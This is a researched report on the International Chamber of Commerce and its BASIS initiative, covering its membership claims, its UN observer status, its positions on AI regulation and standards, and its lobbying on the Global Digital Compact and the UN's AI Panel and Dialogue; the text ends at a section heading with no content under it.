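# The International Chamber of Commerce and AI governance at the United Nations

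## What are the ICC and BASIS, and who speaks for them?

The International Chamber of Commerce (ICC) is a business organisation founded in 1919 and based in Paris. It is unrelated to the International Criminal Court, which has the same initials. Companies know it mainly for its arbitration court and its standard rules for trade, but it also lobbies governments on subjects such as tax, climate and now artificial intelligence. At the United Nations, it does much of its digital lobbying through an initiative called Business Action to Support the Information Society (BASIS), which gathers companies' views on internet and digital policy and presents them in UN meetings.

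### The forums and agreements

The World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS) was a UN summit, held in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, on how the internet and other digital technology could serve development. Governments agreed there that companies, civil society and technical experts should take part in internet governance alongside them, an arrangement called the multistakeholder model. The General Assembly reviewed the results in 2015 and 2025, and the 2025 review is called WSIS+20.

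The Internet Governance Forum (IGF) came out of the Tunis summit and has met every year since 2006. Officials, companies, campaigners and engineers discuss policy there as equals, but the forum makes no binding decisions.

The Global Digital Compact is a non-binding agreement on digital cooperation that UN member states adopted in September 2024. It covers internet access, data and AI, among other subjects, and led the UN to set up a panel of scientists on AI and a recurring dialogue on AI among governments and others.

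Outside the UN, the G20 brings together 19 large economies, the European Union and the African Union, whose leaders meet once a year. An official business forum, the B20, sends them recommendations. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI Principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The principles are non-binding and cover topics such as transparency, safety and accountability. The ICC's position on AI builds on them.

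### Members, and the figure of 45 million

Most companies join the ICC through a national committee, which sets its own fees, recruits locally and pays a contribution to the Paris headquarters. ICC United Kingdom's *FAQ’s* page gives the number of committees as 90, while an ICC brochure (2025) gives it as almost 100. Most share premises with a national chamber of commerce, but the British committee is independent. The United States Council for International Business (USCIB), a larger lobby group, runs the American committee. The Chinese committee is within the government agency responsible for trade, so describing the ICC as "private sector" is imprecise in at least one large country.

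A firm can join directly where no committee exists. The ICC's *Become a member* page lists 2025 fees from €400 for a small firm in a low-income country to €2,500 for a larger one in a high-income country. Chambers of commerce can join too.

The ICC describes itself as representing, reaching, or being the collective voice of over 45 million companies in more than 170 countries. These are different claims, and the ICC does not appear to publish how it counts the companies. Earlier figures are the best clue to what the number means. USCIB, the ICC's American committee, credited it with "hundreds of thousands of member companies" in *ICC Appoints Seasoned International Executive as New Secretary General* (2009). USCIB's *Former Ambassador John Danilovich Elected ICC Secretary General* (2014) put the figure at over six million companies, chambers and associations. ICC Belgium's *IGF Key Business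 Messages 2018* (2018) still gave over six million. By 2019, the ICC's profile on the Internet Governance Forum schedule gave more than 45 million.

No organisation recruits 39 million companies in about a year, so the counting method must have changed. Most likely, the larger figure includes every business that belongs to a chamber of commerce in the ICC's network, whether or not it chose to join the ICC. Fee income supports this explanation. Forty-five million firms paying the lowest direct fee would bring in €18 billion a year, whereas the British office, the fifth-largest contributor in the network, sends the Paris headquarters €220,000.

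The figure is best read as a measure of how far the network extends, not as a count of paying members, still less of companies that have seen or approved an ICC position on AI. The ICC also says these companies employ over one billion people in total, an average of about 22 each. The typical company in the count is small, but the people who lead the ICC's digital work mostly come from very large companies.

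### From a summit committee to a seat at the General Assembly

The ICC founded BASIS in 2006 to continue the work of a temporary committee, according to the ICC's *Submissions from entities in the United Nations system, international organizations* (2024), a report to the UN commission that follows up the 2003 and 2005 summits. The ICC had led that committee, the Coordinating Committee of Business Interlocutors, which organised companies' participation in the summits. The summits set up further meetings, above all the IGF, and business leaders wanted the coordination to continue. The ICC also writes there that others recognise BASIS as the "de facto focal point" for business in these processes, but it does not say who they are. BASIS has attended every IGF, and in 2013 nine of its members had places on the advisory group that plans the forum, according to USCIB's *Business Playing a Big Role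 in Leadup to Key Internet Forums*.

The ICC also sought observer status in the General Assembly, which took four years to get. France requested it on the ICC's behalf in August 2012, but a 1994 rule reserves that status for states and intergovernmental organisations, and the ICC is neither. The Assembly put off the decision twice, and in the 2014 session the sponsors dropped the request. France tried again in September 2016. The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* summary records that supporters argued that business had no representation among the permanent observers and that the UN's development goals depended on private companies. Several delegations still objected that the ICC did not meet the 1994 rule.

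The committee approved the request without a vote once France had added paragraphs that described the ICC as a unique case and left the 1994 rule as it was. Russia and Venezuela went along with the decision but stressed that it set no precedent, according to the United Nations' *As Seventy-First Session Concludes, Sixth Committee Upholds Tradition*. The full General Assembly adopted the resolution, *Observer status for the International Chamber of Commerce in the General Assembly*, on 13 December 2016, and the ICC took its seat on 1 January 2017.

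From 1946 until then, the ICC had held consultative status, the usual standing of non-governmental organisations at the UN. It gave that status up as redundant, and the UN's Economic and Social Council (ECOSOC) recorded the change in *Withdrawal of the consultative status of the non-governmental organization* (2017). The ICC still describes itself, in *A seat for business at the UN General Assembly*, as the only private sector organisation with observer status.

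An observer has a standing invitation to the Assembly's sessions and may speak in formal meetings after the member states. According to *The GA Handbook* (Ruder, Nakano and Aeschlimann, 2017), which the Swiss mission to the UN publishes, an observer of the ICC's kind cannot vote, co-sponsor a resolution, raise a point of order or claim a right of reply, and it cannot always attend closed meetings. The limit on attendance may matter most to a lobbyist, because delegations negotiate their texts in informal meetings, and the most restricted of those admit only member states, the Holy See, Palestine and the European Union.

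These rights are modest, but other groups lack them. A civil society organisation can speak in the Assembly's plenary only if a resolution or decision provides for it. Svenja Brunkhorst and Jens Martens of the Global Policy Forum, which monitors the UN, made this disparity their main complaint in December 2016. In Social Watch's *World’s largest business association gets direct voice in UN decision making*, they pointed out that trade unions and civil society groups were not on the list of observers, and warned that the ICC's observer status would widen the imbalance between corporate interests and everyone else. They also objected to how the ICC would use the seat, citing its opposition to a binding human rights treaty on transnational corporations.

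### Who drafts, who approves and who presents

Formally, the ICC's Global Digital Economy Commission, one of its 12 policy commissions, writes the positions, and BASIS presents them at UN meetings. According to the ICC's *Internet policy* page, BASIS keeps to what the Commission has agreed. National committees nominate the Commission's members, who are experts, mostly from companies, and meet twice a year.

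The paid staff in Paris, the secretariat, do more of the writing than this suggests. The ICC's *Global Digital Economy Commission Meeting Summary* (2024), an internal document available on ICC Sweden's website, shows how the ICC produces a paper. In May 2024, 62 people from 28 countries met in New York and online. They discussed a draft of the ICC's general statement on AI, which members had received beforehand. The secretariat worked their comments into a second draft, and a smaller project group on AI took over to finish it. Company case studies were to follow over the summer. A cybersecurity paper on the same agenda also had to be adopted by the ICC's Executive Board before publication.

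The same document describes a second route into UN negotiations that bypasses BASIS. The UN was then close to finishing a treaty on cybercrime, and the ICC disliked the draft. The secretariat planned to send the national committees a list of key messages and an open letter to pass to contacts in their own governments before the final session. As an observer, the ICC cannot vote, but the governments that can vote settle much of their position at home, where the national committees are.

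The Commission and BASIS belong to the same organisation and share staff. AFICTA's *Elizabeth Thomas-Raynaud*, an undated profile from an African technology industry association, describes Thomas-Raynaud as directing BASIS and leading the ICC's digital policy work at the same time. The ICC's Paris secretariat is also small. ICC United Kingdom estimates that it has about 200 staff, 60% of whom work for the arbitration court, which leaves roughly 80 for everything else.

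### The people

The ICC's chair is a business leader who presides over the organisation. Recent chairs have served for two years. The Secretary General runs the staff and usually speaks for the ICC in public. A World Council of national committees and members elects both.

John Denton, an Australian lawyer and former diplomat, has been Secretary General of the ICC since 2018. The World Council elected him unanimously that March, according to Maritime Professional's *Denton elected Secretary General of ICC* (2018). He still held the post in December 2026, when Reuters interviewed him about American tariffs for a story that AsiaOne published as *Commerce group head downplays threat of trade war from latest Trump tariffs* (2026). He also takes part in the G20 process as co-chair of a B20 taskforce on finance and infrastructure.

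Earlier Secretaries General spoke for BASIS in person. Jean Rozwadowski, a former MasterCard and American Express executive, took office in July 2009 and addressed the IGF in Egypt that November on behalf of both the ICC and BASIS. In *Internet Governance Forum 2009 Opening speech*, Rozwadowski (2009) asked for the forum to continue in its existing format and argued that people could speak frankly there because they had not come to negotiate. Jean-Guy Carrier became acting Secretary General in July 2010 and won election the following January. John Danilovich, a former US ambassador, served from June 2014 to April 2018. He attended the 2014 forum in Turkey and, in remarks that USCIB reported, credited BASIS and the Commission with enabling the ICC to lead business engagement there.

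The current chair is Harsh Pati Singhania, who runs the Indian company JK Paper. The ICC (2026) announced his election on 11 June 2026, and he was still in office in early December, according to the ICC's *Chairmanship and Secretary General* page. He succeeded Philippe Varin, a former head of the carmaker PSA Peugeot Citroën, who had been chair since June 2024 and is now honorary chair. Varin's predecessor was Maria Fernanda Garza, a Mexican executive who held the post from 2022 and also sat on the IGF's Leadership Panel.

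Rene Summer, a director of government and policy advocacy at the Swedish telecoms company Ericsson, chairs the Global Digital Economy Commission. The ICC's *Policy commissions* page still listed Summer as chair in late November 2026. Terms last three years, and the ICC chair can renew them once. The ICC's *Global Digital Economy Commission Meeting Summary* (2023) shows that Summer was already chairing meetings in December 2023, so Summer's first term must be over or about to end.

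The six vice-chairs come from Microsoft, Alibaba, Mastercard, Telefónica, the travel technology company Amadeus and the Ghanaian firm Margins Group. An older list, in ICC India's *Digital Economy*, has Joseph Alhadeff of Oracle as chair, and its vice-chairs included people from Microsoft, Telefónica and AT&T. The preference for large companies is partly deliberate. In its *Guiding principles for Commission Chair selection* (2020), the ICC asked for a senior executive responsible for digital policy at a member company, though it also asked for someone from an under-represented region and sector.

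BASIS has had its own chairs, but it is unclear who holds the post now. S. Ramadorai spoke as chair at a WSIS meeting in May 2013. Ilham Habibie, an Indonesian company president, followed in June 2014. The most recent chair on the public record appears to be Diego Molano Vega, a former Colombian technology minister, whom the ICC (2018) named in April 2018. The ICC's current description of BASIS does not mention a chair.

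Two staff members matter more to the ICC's day-to-day work on AI than any of the chairs. Timea Suto was Global Digital Policy Lead in 2024. In that role Suto briefed the Commission on AI, coordinated the lobbying on the Global Digital Compact and was responsible for the ICC's report to the UN on WSIS. Meni Anastasiadou was the contact for members who wanted to help draft papers or join the project group on AI. The ICC's published lists of officers leave out its digital policy staff, so they do not show whether either still has the same job in December 2026.

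### Who pays for BASIS

Very little is public about who belongs to BASIS or funds it. ICC United Kingdom describes the ICC as a whole as privately funded, with income from membership, sponsorship, events and publications, plus some government money for particular projects, but does not break this down for BASIS. The ICC describes BASIS as a hub of multinationals, smaller firms and associations from around the world, but its public page on the initiative gives no budget and no list of members or sponsors. Outsiders can see which companies hold the leading positions in the Commission, but not which ones pay for presenting its positions at the UN.

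## What rules for AI does the ICC ask for?

The ICC accepts that governments should regulate AI. It asks them to focus binding duties on high-risk uses, to keep their rules compatible with other countries' rules, and to let companies show compliance by following international standards that industry helps to write. In its main papers, the ICC proposes no limits on the most capable models.

### The four pillars

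The ICC groups its other work on AI under a general statement, the *Overarching Narrative on AI* (2024). The main text is now online as *Business considerations for the trustworthy, responsible and ethical development of AI* (2025), which describes four "pillars" of AI governance: principles and codes of conduct, regulation, technical standards, and industry self-regulation.

The ICC wants governments to build on existing agreements on AI principles instead of writing competing ones. Its list includes the OECD AI Principles, a UN General Assembly resolution of March 2024, UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and a G7 code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. None of these is binding, and companies would apply them through their own internal policies.

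The ICC thinks that the law should require developers and deployers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that build a system and those that put it to use) to manage risks systematically, provide for human oversight, govern and secure their data, document the system, keep records and be transparent. These duties closely follow those in the AI Act, which the European Union adopted in 2024. But the ICC does not ask other countries to copy the Act, and it describes without criticism the approach of Singapore, Japan and the UK, which rely more on guidance and existing laws. Its position is closer to advice for countries that choose to regulate than to a call for every country to do so.

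Technical standards are agreed documents that describe how to do something, such as assess the risks of an AI system. The ICC wants companies to adopt them and governments to rely on them when they put AI laws into practice.

Under self-regulation, companies write their own rules, join voluntary initiatives and publish safety policies for their most advanced models. The ICC concedes that because these commitments are voluntary, public trust will depend on continued dialogue with governments and openness about progress. The ICC has had a self-regulatory code for advertising since 1937, and it now publishes a guide to applying that code to AI.

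The Narrative comes with case studies from member companies. Orange, the French telecoms company, describes a data and AI ethics council of 11 outside experts, created in 2021, which gives non-binding opinions to the company's executive committee. Google describes an internal event where staff tried to make its language models misbehave, producing more than 2,600 safety-focused conversations.

The ICC presents such examples as evidence that voluntary approaches are effective, but they are better evidence that the procedures exist than that they work. Orange gives no case in which the council's advice changed a product, and Google does not say what faults it found or fixed. The companies supplied the material themselves, after the ICC asked members for descriptions of 200 words or less.

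### How the text changed in 2024

Drafts on ICC Sweden's website show how the ICC arrived at this position. The ICC secretariat wrote the first version in March 2024. In the margin, Timea Suto asked the drafting group which international frameworks to highlight, which policy areas to add and how to sort the case studies. This draft did not yet include the four pillars. In it, the secretariat openly opposed some kinds of law, writing that governance needed support from the bottom up "instead of top-down, centrally mandated, oftentimes restrictive and rigid regulations".

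Volunteers from member companies then added material, and the ICC gave the resulting draft to the Global Digital Economy Commission for its May meeting. The draft still attacked top-down regulation, but it now also demanded that developers and deployers of high-risk AI used with critical infrastructure be required to "build and install safety brakes". A year earlier, Microsoft had called for safety brakes on AI that controls critical infrastructure in its own policy blueprint. Stray footers in the May file show that it passed through Telefónica. Both companies have vice-chairs on the Commission, though the draft does not credit anyone with particular passages.

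In July, the ICC (2024) sent members a version under embargo until 9 September. The changes since May were substantial:

- The four pillars appeared, with regulation as one of them.
- The attack on top-down regulation was gone. The ICC now called the AI Act and a Council of Europe treaty on AI "a significant milestone".
- The list of duties for high-risk systems replaced the safety brakes.

The last change made the ICC's position broader but arguably weaker. The new duties apply to every high-risk system, not only those in critical infrastructure. But a safety brake is meant to stop a system, while most of the new duties concern managing and documenting it. Human oversight is the closest of these duties to a brake, but the ICC does not specify that the overseer must be able to shut the system down. The drafts do not include a reason for the change.

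The text has barely changed since. The online version is dated 13 November 2025, but its account of the international AI safety summits stops at Seoul in May 2024. It also describes the technical standard ISO/IEC 42005 as still in development, although the ICC had cited the finished standard in another paper four months earlier. The ICC's later papers are therefore a better guide to its current thinking.

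### The argument for common standards

The fullest of these is the ICC's *AI governance and standards* (2025). The ICC sent members a first draft for comment on 27 March, then sent a final draft, dated 2 June, to the Commission and the national committees for a last review (ICC 2025). It published the paper on 11 July, according to *Harmonised AI standards to reduce fragmented global rules* (ICC 2025).

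The argument starts with the difficulty of selling an AI system in several countries, each of which may define risk or transparency differently and write its own technical requirements. A company then has to test and document the same system more than once, and may have to alter it for some markets.

Europe is the ICC's main example. The International Organisation for Standardisation (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) had already begun publishing AI standards meant for use in any country. But in May 2023, the European Commission asked two European bodies to write standards for the AI Act's high-risk rules. Companies that follow the European standards will be legally presumed to comply with the Act. An ISO standard carries no such presumption unless the European bodies recognise it, so a company could end up following two overlapping sets of requirements.

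The ICC believes that small firms suffer most because they lack the staff and money to deal with each country's rules. Legal advice and an audit cost a small firm nearly as much as a large one, but the large firm can spread the expense over far more sales. On its AI page, the ICC warns that small firms could be shut out, concentrating the benefits of AI in a few businesses and economies. The ICC's *Adopting AI for trade* (2025), a survey with the World Trade Organization, similarly warns that AI could deepen the existing divide, though it could also help small exporters catch up.

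This is plausible, but the standards paper does not estimate compliance costs for firms of any size. Large multinationals also have a strong interest in a single set of rules, because they operate in the most countries.

Standards are meant to solve the problem by separating the goal from the method. A law sets the goal, for example that a company must manage the risks of its AI system, and a standard describes how to meet it. If several countries accept the same standard, the company does the work once and shows the same evidence in each of them, even if their laws differ. This is what the ICC means by "interoperable" rules.

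The ICC's preferred starting point is ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages AI. A company that adopts it must be able to show that it evaluates and reduces risks, documents its data properly and communicates clearly with customers, and independent auditors can check this. Companion standards cover risk management in more detail and how to assess a system's effects on people.

A few of the paper's eight recommendations would shift responsibility towards standards bodies. The ICC wants governments to favour industry-driven international standards over strictly national or regional approaches to compliance. It suggests that governments cite these standards in law, or accept conformity with a standard as enough to meet a legal requirement. It also wants them to use widely supported standards when they buy AI systems, and to offer funding and tax incentives that help companies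 take part in writing standards.

In its paper, the ICC acknowledges that standards bodies often work more slowly than AI develops, that many organisations lack the expertise to apply the standards, and that some participants use the drafting process to promote their own policy or trade interests. It says little about price, which is another obstacle for small firms. It notes that the US government's AI risk management framework is free, but ISO sells most of its standards.

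### Inclusive AI and the July 2026 statement

In July 2025 the ICC published a second paper, *Achieving inclusive AI*, on how poorer countries could share in the benefits of AI. It estimates that 2.6 billion people, about a third of the world's population, have no internet connection or an inadequate one. In Africa, the share is two-thirds.

The paper also has a defensive purpose. The ICC warns on its AI page that growing inequality may lead to pressure for forced technology transfers, taxes, revenue-sharing requirements or protectionism. It opposes all of these and proposes public investment and partnerships with companies instead.

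The paper ends with seven recommendations to policymakers. A year later, the ICC coordinated and published *Joint business statement calls for enabling policy frameworks* (2026) for the first meeting of the UN's Global Dialogue in Geneva. The statement lists seven priorities, most of which cover the same topics as the paper's recommendations.

| Subject | Recommendations of July 2025 | Priorities of July 2026 |
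|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | Invest in clean energy, broadband and sustainable data centres | Invest in energy, connectivity, data centres and cloud services |
| Data and computing | Expand access to high-quality public data | Support high-quality data ecosystems and expand access to computing |
| Skills | Provide digital education and workforce training at all levels | Build AI literacy, digital skills and technical training |
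| Local innovation | Support homegrown AI and under-represented languages | Help start-ups, small firms and researchers meet local needs |
| Rules | Align national strategies with international ethical frameworks; update rules on data governance, privacy and cybersecurity | Adopt risk-based, proportionate and technology-neutral rules that work across borders |
| Standards | Build AI standards into public procurement | Support market-driven standards (part of the priority on rules) |
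| Trust and safety | No separate recommendation | Agree on safety testing, disclosure and redress for users |
| Partnerships | No separate recommendation | Put public-private partnerships at the centre of AI adoption |

The priority on trust and safety is the most important addition. The ICC asks governments to work with companies and researchers on common methods for testing AI systems, what companies should disclose, and ways for users to seek redress, so that "safeguards keep pace with the technology".

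The statement also contains the ICC's clearest position on liability. The Narrative asked only that laws distribute responsibility "appropriately" along the value chain, which runs from the developer of a model to the businesses that build on it and use it. By 2026, the ICC was arguing that obligations should fall on whoever is best placed to identify and manage a given risk, and that liability should reflect each participant's ability to reduce that risk.

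Suppose a bank buys a model to screen loan applications. The developer knows how it trained the model and can test it for general faults, while the bank knows its applicants and can check whether the model treats them fairly. Under the ICC's test, each would answer for the part it controls. This is sensible because it gives the duty to the party that can act on it. Many cases are harder, though. A developer and a customer could each argue that the other was better placed to prevent a failure, and the statement does not specify who should decide or what should happen when nobody was well placed.

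It is unclear who signed the statement. Neither the ICC's text nor the copy hosted by AfICTA, the African technology industry association, lists any signatories. AfICTA's news item, *Business Leaders Call for Inclusive AI Adoption at UN Global Dialogue*, attributes the statement only to "global business leaders".

The two copies also differ. AfICTA's *Joint Business Statement at UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), which has June 2026 in its page headers, lacks the priority on trust and safety and the test for who should bear obligations. It instead has a seventh priority, on policies for which data AI agents, the public and other countries may see, "in order to protect privacy and sovereignty". The ICC's version omits this priority and asks for rules that enable data to flow across borders.

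AfICTA's copy may be an earlier draft, or AfICTA may have added the passage itself. Either way, at least one business group wanted the text to include national control over data, and the version that the ICC published on behalf of business left it out.

### John Denton on the technology industry

In an interview at the 14th World Chambers Congress in Melbourne, Denton, the Secretary General, was blunter than the ICC is in its papers. He said it was "nonsense" for people in technology to think they could dominate the debate on AI regulation, because the rest of society would not accept their views. Capital Brief's *Paris-based econocrat warns 'tech bros' should not dominate the AI regulation debate* reports that he wanted traditional industries and civil society to have more say. The chair of Australia's technology industry association had recently called for urgent changes to copyright law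 so that AI companies could train models on more material.

Denton has a reason to make this argument, because most companies in the ICC's network use AI but do not develop it. Their interests can differ from developers' interests, particularly over liability and copyright. But the vice-chairs of the Global Digital Economy Commission include people from Microsoft and Alibaba, which both develop large AI models. In its 2025 paper on inclusive AI, the ICC takes a middle position on copyright. It wants the law to promote innovation and protect creators' rights, and suggests a voluntary code of conduct for companies that collect training data from the web.

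### Gaps and objections

The ICC accepts legal duties for high-risk systems, common safety tests and redress for users. In the Narrative, it also supports international cooperation to monitor and respond to "globally significant safety and security risks".

The ICC is much less specific about the models that might create such risks. None of the four documents proposes approval before release, a power for governments to stop a model's training or use, or a threshold above which a model would need extra safeguards. The joint statement asks governments and companies to agree on how to test models, but not to make the tests compulsory or to act on a bad result. In the paper on inclusive AI, the ICC argues that access to both proprietary and open-source AI models "must be safeguarded", but does not discuss whether some models might be too dangerous to distribute.

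One explanation is that the ICC claims to represent millions of ordinary businesses, which have a more immediate interest in adopting AI than in controlling its most advanced forms. But frontier AI was already being discussed, including by developers. Chesterman and Hall (2026), in *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, note that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called for a "simple framework" for governing advanced AI on 2 July, four days before the ICC published its statement. On the day the statement was published, the UN's Scientific Panel warned that safeguards were not keeping pace with AI's capabilities, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026).

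Critics also object to the ICC's preferred methods, voluntary commitments and standards. A company can abandon a voluntary commitment when it becomes expensive, and nobody outside the company can enforce it. If a government treats meeting a standard as enough to comply with the law, whoever writes the standard decides much of what the law requires in practice. Companies have the most experts to send to the drafting committees and a direct interest in the result.

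Several critics of voluntary or company-led governance want public institutions to have the final say:

- The International Bar Association's *Setting the standards for AI* contains the argument that people harmed by an AI decision, such as a refused loan, need a right to an explanation and a way to contest it. Regulation turns these expectations into law and keeps technology from outrunning democratic oversight.
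- A post on Völkerrechtsblog, an international law blog, argues that national rules and voluntary corporate commitments leave a gap that no state or industry consortium can close. It proposes a dedicated institution and cites the International Atomic Energy Agency as a precedent.
- Chesterman and Hall also want an international agency, because they think AI is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states.
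- Two civil society coalitions told the Global Dialogue that a few American and Chinese corporations dominate AI and control over 90% of the world's AI data centre capacity, as CADE's *The Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance* (2026) reports.

In its standards paper, the ICC writes that standards can help companies carry out a regulation but cannot extend it, and are "not a substitute for the role of governments". It wants the process of setting standards to be transparent and open to academics, civil society and policymakers as well as industry. It also argues that standards can respond to new technology faster than legislation can.

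The ICC is right that a standard need not weaken a law. A legislature can set a demanding goal, reject a standard that falls short of it and give regulators the power to check the results. Some of the ICC's critics share its concern about fragmentation. The Völkerrechtsblog post, for example, criticizes the patchwork of national rules.

The reply is weaker on who would control the standards. An open committee does little for a consumer group that cannot afford to send anyone to its meetings. The ICC recommends public funding and tax incentives to help companies take part, but recommends no equivalent support for civil society. It also wants new AI standards to "command strong business support", which could let industry block a standard it considered too strict.

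## What did the ICC seek from the Global Digital Compact and the UN's AI bodies?

The ICC wanted the Global Digital Compact to endorse existing AI principles, and its first submission did not ask for any new UN body on AI. When governments decided to create two, the ICC tried to keep them advisory and open to companies. The final rules for both match several of its main requests. But other groups had asked for the same things, and governments left out the requests most specific to the ICC.

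### The 2022 submission

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, proposed the Compact in September 2021, and his technology envoy invited comments. ICC BASIS (2022) prepared an eight-page reply in August, and the ICC submitted it that October. Most of its text on AI restates the OECD's five principles and five recommendations to governments, often word for word.

BASIS wanted the Compact to recognise the AI principles that the OECD and others had already drawn up, and to encourage more countries to adopt and apply them. The G20 had endorsed the OECD's work, so governments would not have had to start again. But most UN members belong to neither the OECD nor the G20.

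In the same submission, BASIS praised the IGF because people there exchange ideas freely instead of negotiating a text. BASIS later asked for the same arrangement when the UN was designing its dialogue on AI.

### The 2023 member survey

The ICC then circulated an online questionnaire from 15 February to 17 March 2023 to gather evidence from its members in support of the submission, and published the results in April (ICC, 2023). Respondents ranked seven topics that Guterres had suggested for the Compact and judged whether each was "well formulated and should be addressed", needed different wording or did not belong in the Compact.

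| Topic | Overall rank | Well formulated and should be addressed | Should not be in the Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connect everyone to the internet | 1 | 63% | 4% |
| Protect data | 2 | 77% | 3% |
| Apply human rights online | 3 | 68% | 2% |
| Avoid internet fragmentation | 4 | 62% | 4% |
| Accountability for discrimination and misleading content | 5 | 72% | 6% |
| Digital commons as a public good | 6 | Not given | Not given |
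| Promote regulation of AI | 7 | 68% | 5% |

AI regulation ranked last, and only 1.1% of respondents ranked it first. In separate questions, 62% said the Compact should not try to regulate AI through the UN or call for processes to do so. But 90% wanted it to recognise existing work on common principles and promote their use.

These answers can be consistent. If the same people answered both questions, at least 30% of them approved of the topic "Promote regulation of artificial intelligence" and also opposed regulation through the UN. They could have wanted the Compact to encourage national laws. They could also have cared more about getting people online, which would explain the low ranking.

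Respondents may also have found it easy to agree with whatever the ICC put to them. The statement that 90% supported closely follows the request BASIS made in its 2022 submission, and the ICC's statements on connectivity and data, also based on that submission, received about as much support. This part of the survey mostly measured whether members approved of a position the ICC had already taken.

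ICC members gave AI regulation a low priority, and most opposed a regulatory role for the UN. The ICC's summary unfairly described this as "little support" for the Compact to discuss the regulation of AI. The topic came last of seven, but the ranking measured which topics members considered most urgent, and one had to come last. Only 5% thought that AI regulation did not belong in the Compact, against 4% for connectivity, the most popular topic.

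The sample was also small. The percentages imply about 99 respondents. For example, 43.4% were from Asia and the Pacific, which matches 43 out of 99. The percentages also imply that about 98 people judged the wording and 91 ranked the topics, so the 1.1% who put AI regulation first was one respondent. An ICC meeting summary from December 2023 describes the respondents as 100 companies from over 40 countries, but not all were companies. Consultancies made up 32% of respondents, law firms 18%, and businesses and business associations together 36%. The rest were chambers of commerce and the ICC's own national committees.

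Respondents chose whether to take part, and half of them worked for firms that sell advice, so the survey cannot show what share of the ICC's members, let alone of the 45 million companies in its network, held a given view. The written comments are still useful for learning which arguments circulate among members who follow UN digital policy. For instance, some respondents preferred guidelines to statutes, and others warned that premature regulation could stunt the technology.

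### From the first draft to the adopted Compact

At that December 2023 meeting, members of the Global Digital Economy Commission warned that the Compact might reduce the say of companies and other non-governmental groups in digital policy. Teleanu's *Global Digital Compact* reproduces the first full draft, which followed in 2024. In that draft, governments would have recognised a "central role" for the UN in supporting AI governance and committed themselves to UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics. The draft also proposed an annual dialogue, a fund with a target of $100 million and a scientific panel that would report every six months. It mentioned the OECD only in a passage on data privacy.

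The ICC lobbied governments during the negotiations. Suto (2024), in *Digital policy developments in the third quarter of 2024*, told members that this lobbying had achieved "important changes" in the Compact's approach to AI, data and internet governance. Suto did not identify the changes or quote the wording the ICC proposed, so the claim is hard to test.

Several changes went in a direction the ICC would have welcomed. The adopted Compact gives the UN an "important" role rather than a central one and drops the six-monthly reports. It also supports a "risk-based approach" to AI governance, a phrase missing from the first draft. Governments replaced the fund with a request for options for voluntary financing.

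However, the ICC did not get what BASIS originally asked for. The AI paragraphs recognise existing efforts in general terms, as the first draft did. They name UNESCO's recommendation, which governments now promise only to take into account, but not the OECD principles. UNESCO was an easier choice for a UN text because nearly every country belongs to it.

The Compact also established the panel and the dialogue, neither of which BASIS had requested. They have no power to regulate, so the outcome was compatible with what most survey respondents wanted.

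### The April 2025 response

Costa Rica and Spain led the talks on how the two bodies would work. They published a first full draft, called the zero draft, on 19 March 2025, according to CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025). In April the ICC responded with comments on specific paragraphs.

The ICC was mainly concerned that the Scientific Panel would duplicate work done elsewhere. It wanted the Panel to collect and explain existing knowledge, not conduct new research, and proposed naming the OECD and national AI safety institutes as sources. It also asked what "model biases" meant in a passage that would have had the Panel identify them. The ICC argued that the Panel needed scientists from companies because many advances in AI come from the private sector, and it wanted every sector to be equitably represented in the Panel's working groups.

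The ICC objected to describing the Global Dialogue as an "intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform". It feared that this would lead to separate meetings for governments and for everyone else, and it preferred the Compact's phrase, "governments and all relevant stakeholders". It supported non-binding outcomes so that participants could exchange experience without "becoming drawn into negotiations over wording of text". It also asked whether the Dialogue would complement or replace the international AI summits that had begun in Britain in 2023.

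The UN General Assembly adopted the final resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The table compares the ICC's requests with the zero draft and the resolution.

| Subject | ICC position | Zero draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's research | Summarise existing knowledge; no new research | Scientific assessments, including by "undertaking analysis" | Assessments "synthesizing and analysing existing research" |
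| Scientists from companies | Include them among the members | Selection by expertise; no mention of companies | Selection by expertise; no mention of companies |
| Nominations | Open to all sectors | Nominations from states, stakeholders and expert networks | Open call, with "due consideration" for states' nominees |
| Panel's size | Welcomed a small expert committee | 20 experts and a separate committee of 40 advisers | One panel of 40 |
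| Participants in the Dialogue | "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" | "Intergovernmental and multi-stakeholder platform" | "Governments and all relevant stakeholders" |
| Dialogue's outcomes | Non-binding, with no negotiation over text | Summary by the Co-Chairs | Summary by the Co-Chairs, plus government talks on "common understandings" |
| Intellectual property | Include it in the work of both bodies | No mention | No mention |
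| OECD | Name it as a source for the Panel and a partner for the Dialogue | No mention | No mention |

The changes that most clearly match the ICC's requests concern existing research and who takes part in the Dialogue. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* (2025) shows that both had appeared by 15 May. The reference to model biases also disappeared.

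The Panel includes company scientists, as the ICC wanted, although the ICC did not get the wording it sought. Members serve in a personal capacity and no sector has reserved seats, but the United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists the private sector among their backgrounds.

Governments took longer to settle what the Dialogue should produce. Under the May draft, the General Assembly would adopt a declaration on AI governance. In June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) replaced this with a chapter on AI in the later review of the Compact. According to CADE's *Fourth revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), the declaration was back by 17 July, this time through formal negotiations among governments.

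The final text is a compromise. The Co-Chairs of the second Dialogue, in 2027, will consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance. These would carry less weight than a declaration but would still require the kind of bargaining among governments that the ICC had hoped to avoid.

### Did the ICC cause the changes?

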